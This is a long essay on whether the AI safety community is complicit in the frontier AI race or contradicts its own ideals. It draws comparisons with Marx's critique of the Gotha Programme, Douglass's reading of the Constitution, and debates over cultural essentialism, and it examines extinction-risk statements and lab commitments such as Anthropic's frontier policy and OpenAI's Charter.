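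Supporters of the labs gave them work, money and credibility. It is harder to say what those supporters could have known. A commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs, had praised an early paper on training language models from human feedback. This surprised Ngo, who said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that such research had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

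Withholding support could also set a group back. Jan Kulveit said that in early 2023 his research group in Prague, the Alignment of Complex Systems group, discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. The group published nothing about these ideas and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since grown. Kulveit argued that the community gives almost no credit for steps people decline to take. He added that Daniel Kokotajlo might never have become known for his integrity if he had refused to join OpenAI. If so, the community both tolerated work at the labs and rewarded people for having done it.

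### Why advocates stayed on good terms with the labs

Alexander's 2022 explanation of the community's friendliness with AI companies is useful evidence of what people knew then. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as members of one happy "fossil fuel community" who went to the same parties. AI safety worked like this, he wrote, and its supporters kept founding AI companies and leading investment in them. He thought OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, and he expected Anthropic to abandon its caution sooner or later.

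He still advised against a campaign to shame the companies, because it would do most harm to those capable of feeling shame, which he then thought included DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he argued, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that took the danger less seriously. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a delay of thirty years might give researchers time to transform the field.

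He also thought the alliance was useful. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and they might agree to temporary precautions or help draft regulation. Most AI researchers were neutral or mildly positive about safety, but if safety advocates attacked AI research, researchers might start to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim". But when he asked AI policy specialists what the plan was, some told him that somebody else was probably working on it.

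This was a serious argument, and nobody could have refuted it in 2022 by pointing to the benefits the community received. Its weakness was the premise that less careful people would otherwise take the lead. Ngo supposes that the team behind ChatGPT justified the launch with much the same argument, that somebody else would do it if they didn't. But he points out that the people most likely to do it were alignment-minded researchers at rival labs, who were telling themselves the same thing. If he is right, members of the community could have removed part of the threat they were responding to by agreeing with each other to hold back.

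By Alexander's account, the movement's well-read members knew of the objection, discussed it and decided to keep the alliance, so it is hard to excuse them on grounds of ignorance. Outsiders had less information, partly because the labs controlled what their staff said. A commenter who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalled that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. It took months of internal lobbying to relax this rule, and the commenter attributed the resistance to middle managers, not to the company's leaders.

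### How support has been withdrawn

In August 2026 Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had yet publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier of AI. Jacob Coxon resigned in September. In October Yoshua Bengio called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. Resignations and public appeals matter even if the labs lose only a few employees, because they let people with private doubts discover that others share them.

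Bengio's call faces the objection that Alexander raised about shame. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that the people building AI need to be afraid of it, and that if everyone who is afraid quits, only the fearless will be left to build it. How much this matters depends on how much influence worried employees have. Marks, himself a worried employee, thinks that joining a lab to gain political leverage over it is currently a weak strategy, and he expects employees to lose influence rapidly as AI takes over more of the research. He does recommend joining a lab's safety team, as well as several organisations outside the labs. His testimony therefore supports Bengio's call as it applies to capabilities staff, but leaves some safety researchers a reason to stay.

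Others have given up on the movement as well as the labs. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has become entangled with the AI industry and is too willing to let AI systems take over from people. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. Ngo, by contrast, hopes that a few people within the field will recognise its mistakes and rebuild it.

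The stock-market listing also made the question of who benefits more pressing. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted in September that the listing would bring billions of dollars to effective altruism. A commenter on Ngo's essay asked who would receive the money if Anthropic gave away $5 billion next year, and suspected that it would go to people who already had status or cultivated the donors. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, one reader suggested that anyone with influence over an AI company's risk assessments should ideally hold no shares in such companies.

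However, people aren't to blame for something just because they benefit from it. Effective altruism includes people who work on global health and have had nothing to do with AI. If Anthropic's staff give some of their new wealth to a malaria charity, the charity's employees will have benefited from the AI race without contributing to it. They may have to decide whether to accept the money, but they don't have to answer for how Anthropic made it.

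### Complicity and contradiction

If a community meets the conditions for blame, and the AI race is as harmful as critics believe, then the community is complicit in that harm. A community can be complicit without contradicting its ideals, and can contradict them without being complicit. For example, an investor who has never thought about safety could be complicit in a reckless race without betraying any of his beliefs. A campaigner who condemned all AI labs and then founded one with no chance of success would contradict himself but add nothing to the danger.

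Calling someone complicit in a harm also requires a judgement about the outcome. Ngo declines to say whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world, so strictly speaking he can't show that anyone was complicit in a harm. He concludes that the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds, and this conclusion does depend on the community's professed ideals. People trusted researchers at the labs partly because they belonged to a community that claimed to put safety first. A community that asks for trust on this basis can forfeit it by failing to enforce the ideal, even if the community isn't an agent and none of its members is a hypocrite. This is the closest Ngo's argument comes to the charge of contradiction. It gives outsiders a reason to stop deferring to AI safety, but it doesn't show that AI safety has contradicted itself.

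### Who belongs

Anyone who blames a community has to say who is in it. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, the members of this coalition can't agree on a name for themselves. One commenter on Ngo's essay said there was no community at all, only "a messy network of ideas and relationships and money" with no rule for admitting or excluding anybody.

Ngo cited the investment fund Situational Awareness as an example of AI safety people speeding up AI, because it had invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. Two readers objected that the fund didn't represent AI safety, and one of them noted that its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, openly wants America to race ahead. But Aschenbrenner had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and a third reader pointed out that the fund's research director, Carl Shulman, had once worked at the Machine Intelligence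 Research Institute. Ngo concluded that such people were central to AI safety, especially in their social ties. The fund is outside the community if membership depends on wanting to slow the race, but inside it if membership depends on careers and friendships. A critic who chooses the definition of membership after seeing the conduct can therefore reach either verdict.

The mountain example suggests a better rule, since the climbers form a group only through what they have done. By this rule, the people responsible for the labs are those who worked for them, funded them or vouched for them, whatever they call themselves. Those who merely kept quiet belong to the group only if others would have listened to them and took their silence for approval. Christiano might qualify, but an unknown student would not. The rule is fair, but under it the accusation no longer applies to "AI safety" as such,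 because many people who use that name are not responsible and some who would reject it are.

### People who objected early

The same rule largely excuses early objectors. Ben Hoffman criticised the community's approach to the labs long before most people did, and Ngo accepts that the wider community took little notice, so a critic can hardly blame Hoffman for what others did afterwards. Ngo also cites with approval Habryka's criticism of the case for training models on human feedback. Habryka reported that in his own circle, working at a lab seriously damages a person's reputation. Another commenter avoids close friendships with lab employees and keeps a distance from anyone who joins a lab. These people withheld the approval that Ngo says the community gave too freely, so his description of its norms doesn't fit them.

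People who objected only in private are a harder case. The commenter from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team argued with colleagues but stayed at the company, and is confident that the research in question did nothing for capabilities. If so, this person contributed little to the race directly. But an objection made only inside the company can't help anyone outside it to refuse, and the company can still point to the objector as proof that it employs people who care.

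Ngo himself objected late. He admits that he has money and prestige from working at OpenAI, and that this should make readers more sceptical of his advice. One reader observed that criticising the labs has also brought him status, so he too may be following an incentive. Neither fact makes his account false, but writing the essay doesn't undo his earlier support. Likewise, Yudkowsky's later opposition to the labs doesn't undo the introduction he made for DeepMind's founders in 2010. Whether he deserves any blame for it depends on what he could have foreseen before anyone had seen how such a company would behave.

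## How critics of other divided targets chose what to criticise

Karl Marx also had to decide how far he should answer for people he didn't control. In the early 1870s the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin blamed him for everything Wilhelm Liebknecht, a leader of one of Germany's two socialist parties, did, though Marx lived in London and rarely interfered. In 1875 that party agreed to merge with its rival, and newspapers printed a draft of their joint programme. Marx attacked the draft clause by clause in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*. Two quarrelling parties had produced it, but he could treat it as a single target because both were about to adopt it.

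### A programme adopted by two parties

One of the parties took its inspiration from Ferdinand Lassalle, who had died in 1864. The other, known as the Eisenach party, was closer to Marx. German History in Documents and Images records that they disagreed about socialist theory, trade unions, the role of the state and Bismarck, but that members of both knew unity would make them stronger. They met in Gotha from 22 to 27 May 1875.

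The compromise produced a draft with conflicting positions. Lassalle's followers contributed the doctrine that, compared with the working class, all other classes are "only one reactionary mass". The draft also listed democratic demands, such as universal suffrage and a people's militia. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, pointed out in a letter that seven of these came directly from the programme of the People's Party, which represented the democratic lower middle class. The new party would therefore denounce that class as reactionary while campaigning for its demands. Engels also asked how the Eisenach party could have worked with the People's Party for years if the latter belonged to the reactionary mass.

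Before the merger, this was a disagreement between two parties. A Lassallean could scorn the lower middle class and an Eisenacher could co-operate with it without either being inconsistent. Once a congress had adopted both views, a single party professed them, whatever its members privately thought. The two sides now belonged to a larger body that spoke for both, a premise that critics of AI safety usually lack. A delegate could still have replied that workers may want the vote for reasons of their own, so the clash is closer to an embarrassment than a strict contradiction.

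A more serious problem was the draft's call to abolish the wage system "together with the iron law of wages". Lassalle's law was that wages stay on average at the bare minimum because population growth always produces too many workers. Marx objected that abolishing wage labour would abolish its laws too, so the addition was pointless. He added that if Lassalle's argument from population were correct, the law would hold in every kind of society, and abolishing wage labour could not end it.

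The delegates changed the wording. In the version they adopted, *The Gotha Program* of the Socialistic Working Men's Party of Germany, the party aims "to destroy the Iron Law of Wages by abolishing the system of wage-labour". This removes the redundancy but makes the other difficulty worse, because the party now relied on abolishing wage-labour to destroy the law, which couldn't work if Lassalle's reason for the law was right. The delegates could have avoided this difficulty by giving a different reason for the law, but the programme contains none.

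Other changes did improve the draft. It had promised workers the "undiminished" proceeds of their labour. Marx replied that any society must first set something aside to replace worn-out equipment, run schools and support people who can't work, and the final text dropped the word. It also replaced a vague hope for the brotherhood of peoples with a resolution to fulfil the duties that an international movement imposes, much as Engels had suggested. A party can correct its written programme when a critic finds a fault, which a loose network can't do because it has no comparable document.

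Choosing a text as the target doesn't make the criticism immanent, however. Marx rejected the iron law of wages mainly because he believed he had a better theory, which the Lassalleans had never accepted. His corrections to the party's economics are therefore external criticism, and his critique is immanent only where he uses the party's own commitments against it.

Marx thought the parties should have worked together for some time before writing a statement of principles. He warned that the whole world would measure the movement by such a programme, and said an agreement to act against a common enemy would have been enough. Engels added that groups that unite should write down what they agree on and leave out what they dispute. *The MisAnthropic Statement* roughly fits Marx's advice, since it asks people to join a complaint about one company, not to adopt common principles.

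Marx meant to disown the Gotha programme publicly, and wrote that he had a duty not to recognise it "even by diplomatic silence". But he and Engels kept silent. Engels explained in October 1875 that both workers and hostile newspapers were reading communist ideas into the programme that weren't there, and that he and Marx didn't need to object while this continued. He published Marx's notes only in 1891, after Marx had died and the party itself had abandoned the programme as inadequate. Marx and Engels were guilty of the kind of silence that Ngo complains about in AI safety, even though they had recognised the problem in advance.

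Engels had also predicted that the merger wouldn't last a year. It did, and Prometheus' *The Long Road to the Gotha Programme* (2026) argues that the programme succeeded despite Marx and Engels's pessimism. If so, a party can contradict itself in print and still achieve much of what it wants, so showing that a movement contradicts itself is weak evidence that it is failing.

### Slavery and the Constitution

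Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, charged the United States with inconsistency over slavery, even though the Americans who condemned it and those who practised it were opposing camps that never merged or reconciled their views. In *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, a speech he gave in July 1852 to a mostly white audience at a meeting of the Ladies' Anti-Slavery Society in Rochester, New York, he spoke of "your national inconsistencies" and said that slavery "brands your republicanism as a sham". Many of his listeners presumably hated slavery as much as he did.

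Douglass could say "your" to his Rochester audience because the institutions he attacked were also theirs. The Fugitive Slave Law, which Congress passed in 1850, let slaveholders hunt people in states that had banned slavery. "New York has become as Virginia," he said. By his account, a judge earned ten dollars for sending a captive into slavery and five for setting him free. Even if people in Rochester detested the law, their government enforced it in their state.

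Some of the inconsistencies Douglass listed were within the federal government's own policy. It treated the slave trade from Africa as piracy and paid for a naval squadron to stop it, but it let dealers sell people from one American state to another. Other inconsistencies were in the slaveholders' own conduct. Virginia punished black people with death for 72 crimes, and white people for only two of them. Douglass argued that nobody makes such laws for animals, so the slaveholders had already conceded that a slave was a responsible human being. This argument applied even to slaveholders who didn't profess equality, because it relied on what their own laws assumed.

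William Lloyd Garrison, the editor of the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator*, had criticised the same shared institutions twenty years earlier. His *On the Constitution and the Union* (1832) addressed New Englanders who believed that slavery was none of their concern. He replied that the Constitution committed them to help put down slave revolts, and asked whether they were not "the main pillars" of slavery's support. The heterogeneity objection fails here because New Englanders, though they held few slaves, had promised armed help to slaveholders.

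Garrison concluded that the free states should leave the Union. In *The American Union*, published in January 1845, he called the Constitution a "covenant with death" and gave abolitionists the watchword "No union with slaveholders!" Douglass at first agreed, and in his memoir, reproduced in FromThePage's *Life and Times, Second Part*, he recalls having been Garrison's "faithful disciple" on the subject. But when the American Anti-Slavery Society debated in May 1851 whether to recommend only newspapers that regarded the Constitution as pro-slavery, Douglass announced that his own paper no longer qualified. According to The North Star's *Change of Opinion Announced*, Garrison exclaimed, "There is roguery somewhere!"

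In his 1852 speech, Douglass called the Constitution a "glorious liberty document" but did not argue the point at length. He did so in Glasgow in March 1860, in reply to George Thompson, Garrison's leading British supporter. In that speech, *The American Constitution and the Slave*, he offered a different reading of each of the four provisions that Garrison's side relied on.

| Provision | Garrison's reading | Douglass's reading |
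|---|---|---|
| Three-fifths of "all other persons" count towards a state's seats in Congress | Slaveholders gain a permanent share of power | Slave states lose two-fifths of the count they would have if they freed their slaves |
| Congress may not prohibit the "importation" of persons before 1808 | The nation protects the slave trade for at least twenty years | The clause expired 52 years ago, and its purpose was to end the trade |
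| Congress may call out the militia to suppress insurrections | The whole country must crush slave revolts | An anti-slavery president could remove the cause of revolts by ending slavery |
| States must return a person "held to service or labour" who escapes | Every citizen becomes a slave-catcher | The clause covers servants and apprentices under contract, since a slave owes nothing |

Garrison's and Douglass's conclusions about the three-fifths clause depend on what they compare it with. Under the clause, a state with 500,000 free people and 300,000 slaves would have a count of 680,000. That is 180,000 more than if slaves had not counted at all, as Garrison complained, but 120,000 less than if the state had freed them, as Douglass pointed out.

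Garrison and Douglass also disagreed about what to criticise. Garrison judged the Constitution by the Declaration of Independence and the gospel, and accused the framers of trampling on the Declaration. Douglass thought the government had betrayed the Constitution. He compared the government to a ship and the Constitution to its compass, which isn't proved wrong when the captain steers badly. Garrison's supporters therefore refused to vote or hold office, while Douglass wanted abolitionists to win elections and appoint judges who would read the Constitution his way.

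Douglass defended his standard, the text of the Constitution, by arguing that the text was all Americans had adopted. The framers had met behind closed doors, he said, and their debates stayed unpublished for nearly thirty years, so the people could not have agreed to any secret bargain to protect slavery. He treats the Constitution much as Marx treated the Gotha programme, as a text whose adopters are responsible for its wording.

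Douglass's history was less reliable than his principle. He claimed that the Constitutional Convention had reworded the clause on escaped servants so that it wouldn't apply to slaves. The editors of his speech note that the change he had in mind was to a different clause, and that "service" in this one clearly referred to slaves. He also made an argument that didn't depend on the framers' intentions, citing a legal rule that when a law can be read in two ways, one innocent and one wicked, judges must choose the innocent reading. But judges who follow this rule bring a moral judgement to the text, so their standard doesn't come from the text alone. A binding institution can therefore show who is answerable for a practice, but critics may still disagree about which part of the institution counts as its ideal.

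Douglass also objected to leaving the Union because the North would still owe a debt. He said that a man who has robbed people as part of a pirate crew doesn't do his whole duty by climbing into a boat and shouting "No union with pirates!" He must give back what he took. The northern states had helped to enslave people, so they owed them freedom, and secession would only put the victims out of reach.

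### Cultures and traditions

A culture has no programme or constitution, but many critics have tried to judge a culture by its own values. Feminists in particular have argued about whether to criticise a society's treatment of women by that society's standards or by universal ones. The dispute usually begins when someone states what the culture values.

Narayan (1998), in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, objects to that step. She compares it with gender essentialism, the belief that all women share an essential nature. Cultural essentialists likewise assume that all members of a culture share a fixed core of values. Narayan argues that this belief harms feminists, and that some relativists hold it even though they mean to protect other cultures from Western judgement. One of her examples is sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. Most Hindu communities never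 practised it, but colonial officials and their Indian opponents came to argue about it as though it were central to Indian tradition. Both a critic who condemned "Indian culture" for sati and a traditionalist who defended it had therefore accepted one party's description of that culture.

Benhabib, a political philosopher, takes a similar view in *The Claims of Culture* (2002). She describes cultures as changing, overlapping and contested by the people who live in them. Outsiders tend to see a unified whole, partly because they want something definite to explain or control, while insiders know about the disagreements. On this view, anyone who says what a culture believes has already taken a side in one of those disagreements.

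The same warning applies to people who announce what AI safety believes. Someone who says its ideal is never to build what nobody can control has adopted the campaigners' version, and someone who says its ideal is to make sure careful people lead has adopted the builders'. There may be good reasons for either choice, but a critic has to give them rather than repeat that this is what AI safety stands for.

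Benhabib still wants to judge what happens inside cultures, so she proposes principles that every culture must satisfy, including equal rights for members of minorities and the freedom to leave the group one was born into. Max Pensky, in *Comments on Seyla Benhabib, The Claims of Culture*, praises her account of cultural politics but doubts that she reconciles it with principles that bind all cultures in the same way. By showing that a culture has no single set of values, Benhabib made it harder to criticise a culture from within, and she relies largely on standards that don't come from any one culture's understanding of itself.

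The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers critics a way to accept that a group is divided and still have something to criticise. In *After Virtue* (1981), he describes a living tradition as an argument carried on over generations, partly about what the tradition is for. When the staff of a hospital argue about what good medicine is, the argument is part of what makes them members of the same medical tradition. If they all stopped caring about the question, the tradition would be dying, even if they no longer disagreed about anything.

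In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre says that participants in a tradition share some basic agreements, which they refine by arguing with one another and with outsiders who reject them. A doctor and a faith healer who lack such agreements may argue for years without belonging to the same tradition. He also says that a tradition can fail by its own standards, in what he calls an epistemological crisis. Its members find that their methods no longer make progress on problems they consider important, and that further debate only exposes more gaps. A critic can point to such a crisis without claiming that the members ever agreed on an answer.

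Narayan's warning also applies to MacIntyre. Powerful members of a tradition can often decide who takes part in the argument, and can describe the changes they like as development and those they dislike as betrayal. A critic who relies on the recorded debate may miss the people who were left out of it.

### What AI safety has in common

AI safety as a whole has never adopted a programme, though groups of its members have signed joint statements on AI risk. But individual companies have adopted policies, so a critic can read Anthropic's scaling policy as Marx read the Gotha programme, regardless of which employee wanted which clause.

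No institution binds the whole field as the Constitution bound New England. A member of PauseAI has promised Anthropic nothing, and no law requires her to help it. Employees differ because they have agreed to work for a company in the AI race. Douglass's remark about the pirates suggests that a safety researcher who resigns because she thinks her work added to the danger still owes some effort to reduce it. Zarkesh's public letter could count as such an effort.

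The field has a continuing dispute. Amodei and Yudkowsky discussed strategy for AI risk in 2013, Alexander weighed the alliance with the labs in 2022, and Soares was still arguing in 2026 about what the builders owe everyone else. They respond to one another's reasons and share at least the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Mechanize's founders also argue with these people, but mainly to reject that belief, so on MacIntyre's account they look more like outsiders.

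This gives a critic something to examine, but it doesn't support the charge of contradiction, because the participants are only disagreeing with one another. Critics can instead fault how the participants conduct the argument. Ngo does this when he complains that people kept their doubts about the labs private, since members of a tradition can't learn from objections they never hear. A critic who follows MacIntyre would also ask whether, after more than a decade, the two sides are any closer to agreeing on what evidence would settle whether careful people should build. Karnofsky's statement that he could not set a threshold for stopping in advance gives little reason to think they are.

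## Whether the factions share an ideal definite enough to be broken

A critic who charges people with contradiction must point to an ideal that they accepted and then broke. Decades of unresolved argument are not enough. The rival views of the charge first differ over whether the factions share such an ideal. Those who think the factions merely disagree must hold that they share no ideal that forbids founding a lab, while those who blame the community for tolerating the labs usually assume that its members had agreed on something the labs violated.

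To charge the whole field with contradicting its own ideals, a critic needs an ideal that many people in the field accept and that forbids enough for someone to have broken it. The more an ideal forbids, the harder it may be to find wide support for it, because people who want to do what it forbids have a reason to reject it. If a stricter ideal forbids everything a weaker one does and more, anyone who accepts the stricter ideal is also committed to the weaker one, but many people may accept only the weaker one.

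In an imaginary field of 100 people, 40 build frontier AI:

| Ideal | People who accept it | Builders among them | Builders who break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the risk of catastrophe seriously | 95 | 38 | 0 |
| Do not speed up the frontier | 60 | 10 | Up to 10 |
| Do not build frontier AI | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The people who would break the strictest ideal never accepted it, so none of them would be contradicting themselves. Only the middle ideal supports a charge of contradiction, and against at most ten people.

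Vague wording is another way to gain supporters, because people may agree on a phrase that each reads differently. This is a problem for anyone who, like Walzer, looks for a critic's standard in shared understandings.

### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed when Roose (2023) reported it in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also signed, and three years later the center led *The MisAnthropic Statement* against Anthropic.

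Hendrycks told Roose that he kept the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk short to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them. He didn't want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them worked at the leading labs, where this one concrete demand was enough to lose most people's support.

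Signatures are only a rough guide to what people accept. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak were missing from the new list, although both had signed the more demanding letter calling for a pause. People who want a pause presumably think the danger deserves attention, whether or not they sign a sentence saying so.

A signatory who later dismissed the risk as fantasy, or lobbied against any effort to reduce it, would break this ideal, but one who founded a lab wouldn't. Ilya Sutskever, for example, signed as OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the following year. Similarly, a virologist who keeps dangerous viruses in her laboratory can call for the world to prevent pandemics if she thinks her research helps. The critic may reply that nobody who gives a risk priority should knowingly add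 to it. That seems right, but the statement doesn't address whether one more careful lab adds to the risk. Hendrycks left out questions of that kind so that people would sign.

### Safety ahead of capabilities

A more demanding ideal is to advance safety faster than capabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the general idea in 2002, arguing that societies should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Ngo, who complains that researchers let the boundary between safety and capabilities erode, treats advancing safety faster as the original aim of alignment research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic made it a key goal to "differentially accelerate" safety work, and explained that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress there. Campaigners for a halt can accept the principle too,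 since stopping work on capabilities is one way to let safety get ahead.

Builders and campaigners would not mean the same thing by the principle. Suppose researchers need 12 more years to learn how to make very powerful AI safe, and companies will be able to build it in 10. A new lab speeds up safety research by 20% and capabilities by 10%. The safety work now takes 10 years, and powerful AI arrives in about 9.1. A builder can say that the lab honoured the principle, because the gap has shrunk from two years to about eleven months. A campaigner can say that the lab broke it, because powerful AI arrives about eleven months sooner, and still before researchers know how to make it safe.

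The factions may also disagree about which research counts as safety. Anthropic divided its work into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (ways of training models to behave better) and "alignment science" (ways of finding out whether they do). It put training on human feedback in the second category, and acknowledged that the AI safety community often debates whether this "really" was safety research, since it also makes models more valuable. The company thought it was, partly because later safety methods depended on it. If the same technique can count as either safety or capabilities research, a lab's safety record depends heavily on who classifies its work.

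Even undisputed safety research is hard to assess. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample was small and coded by one person, and the result is compatible with as many as 28% of alignment papers citing such a check. But someone who says that safety research has kept ahead is probably relying on many results that nobody but their authors has checked.

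A lab that abandoned safety research while it trained ever larger models would clearly break the principle. So would people who privately believed that their work did more for capabilities than for safety and carried on regardless. Anthropic used fairly strict language when it wrote that "we must make every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, but it immediately warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind the frontier. Critics who quote the first statement must also consider the second, because the company committed itself to balancing the two concerns.

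### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Many critics believe, mostly on the basis of people's memories of private conversations, that Anthropic once promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern discussed the company's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first.

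Other people recall weaker assurances. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the company's document, reported hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front. Another employee, who joined in 2023, had never thought the company ruled out advancing the state of the art, and had understood only that it would think carefully about when to release models.

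| What people understood | Who understood it so | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Release only second-best models | Gwern | Any release that beats every public rival |
| Do not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch | Moskovitz | A release well ahead of every public rival |
| Stay near the front but not at it | An employee, at second hand | Taking the lead |
| Think carefully about each release | An employee, before joining | A careless release |

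At first, Anthropic's conduct fit even the strictest version of the promise. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. That would break the promise Gwern thought he had heard. Whether it would break the one Moskovitz heard is less clear, because a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did better on some tests. According to Zarkesh, the company later came to think that pushing forward was desirable.

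Anthropic now describes a trade-off rather than a promise. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and has at times given up revenue or much of its lead. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, puts one such sacrifice, the delayed release of Mythos, at four months. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that the founders have told investors they would hold back the first Claude again.

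Amodei adds in a footnote that a company can still influence its competitors without leading, though less powerfully. This weakens his case for leading. A company that released only second-best models would have kept some of its influence and done less to speed up everyone else, so he needs to show that the extra influence was worth speeding up the field more.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter about a different commitment, the company's pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Futurism quotes him saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That may be reasonable as strategy, but a promise of restraint that lapses whenever rivals hurry places no limit on the company during a race.

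An investor and a well-informed writer both left conversations with Amodei believing he had made something close to a pledge, though their recollections don't prove that he did. Anthropic benefited from the goodwill that such beliefs created. If he did give them an assurance, the company owed them an explanation when it changed course. Anthropic would then have broken a promise, which is a simpler and more serious complaint than incoherence but applies only to Anthropic.

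### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with a much more exact promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and said it would work out the details case by case. It said it feared a late race with no time for adequate precautions.

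The clause specifies what OpenAI must do and when, but a critic can't prove a breach just by showing that OpenAI still competes. The rival has to be careful, close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, and the Charter appoints no outsider to judge whether it is. Suppose forecasters gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could answer that it was just as close, or that Anthropic didn't share its values. The two companies have reason to doubt each other. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted to control such a technology. To prove a clear breach, a critic would need evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed a rival had met the conditions and kept competing with it.

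Only OpenAI promised, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Amodei worked there in 2018, but the promise did not bind him at his new company, and people who campaign against all the labs never promised to help any of them. If every lab had adopted the clause and agreed on who would judge when it applied, critics would have the shared ideal they need, one that forbids racing at the most dangerous stage.

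### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, asks for much more than the one-sentence statement of 2023. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". An early count on the statement's site showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected.

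Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both statements. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute also reports signatures from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It highlights two company executives, Peng Zhang and Emad Mostaque, who signed the 2023 statement as head of Stability AI. It does not mention any of the three lab heads who signed in 2023.

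The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute's statement soon had about two hundred times as many signatures as the 2023 statement had on its first day. But the charge of contradiction needs an ideal that the factions share, and the people who run the labs did not sign. Tens of thousands of signatures from outside the labs can't make up for that, so the larger total is not a counterexample to the trade-off, even though the statement with more content attracted more people.

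Amodei can't betray this ideal, because he rejects it. He wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". But in the same passage he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. He accepts something like the statement's first condition, with the company's belief in place of a scientific consensus. To hold him to that, critics would have to find out what the company believes.

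The lab researchers who signed are in a more awkward position. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz (TheZvi) takes the signatories to oppose any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He thought a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years. On this reading, a signatory could have kept improving chatbots in 2025 without contradicting herself. But a signatory who now works on a system she expects to become superintelligent would have to explain why she is doing what she wants governments to forbid. She might have an explanation, as Carlsmith did for joining a company whose activity he thinks the world should restrain.

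### How far the field agrees

If people in AI safety had a tacit ideal about the labs, it should show up when someone asks them what the field has done wrong. Euan McLean asked 17 people this for *Big Picture AI Safety*, between March 2023 and February 2024, and found no consensus. Nine said the field relied too much on abstract theory, and eight said it was insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and three thought the community was too close to them. One thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because its wide release of ChatGPT gave the world experience of AI and drew policymakers' attention.

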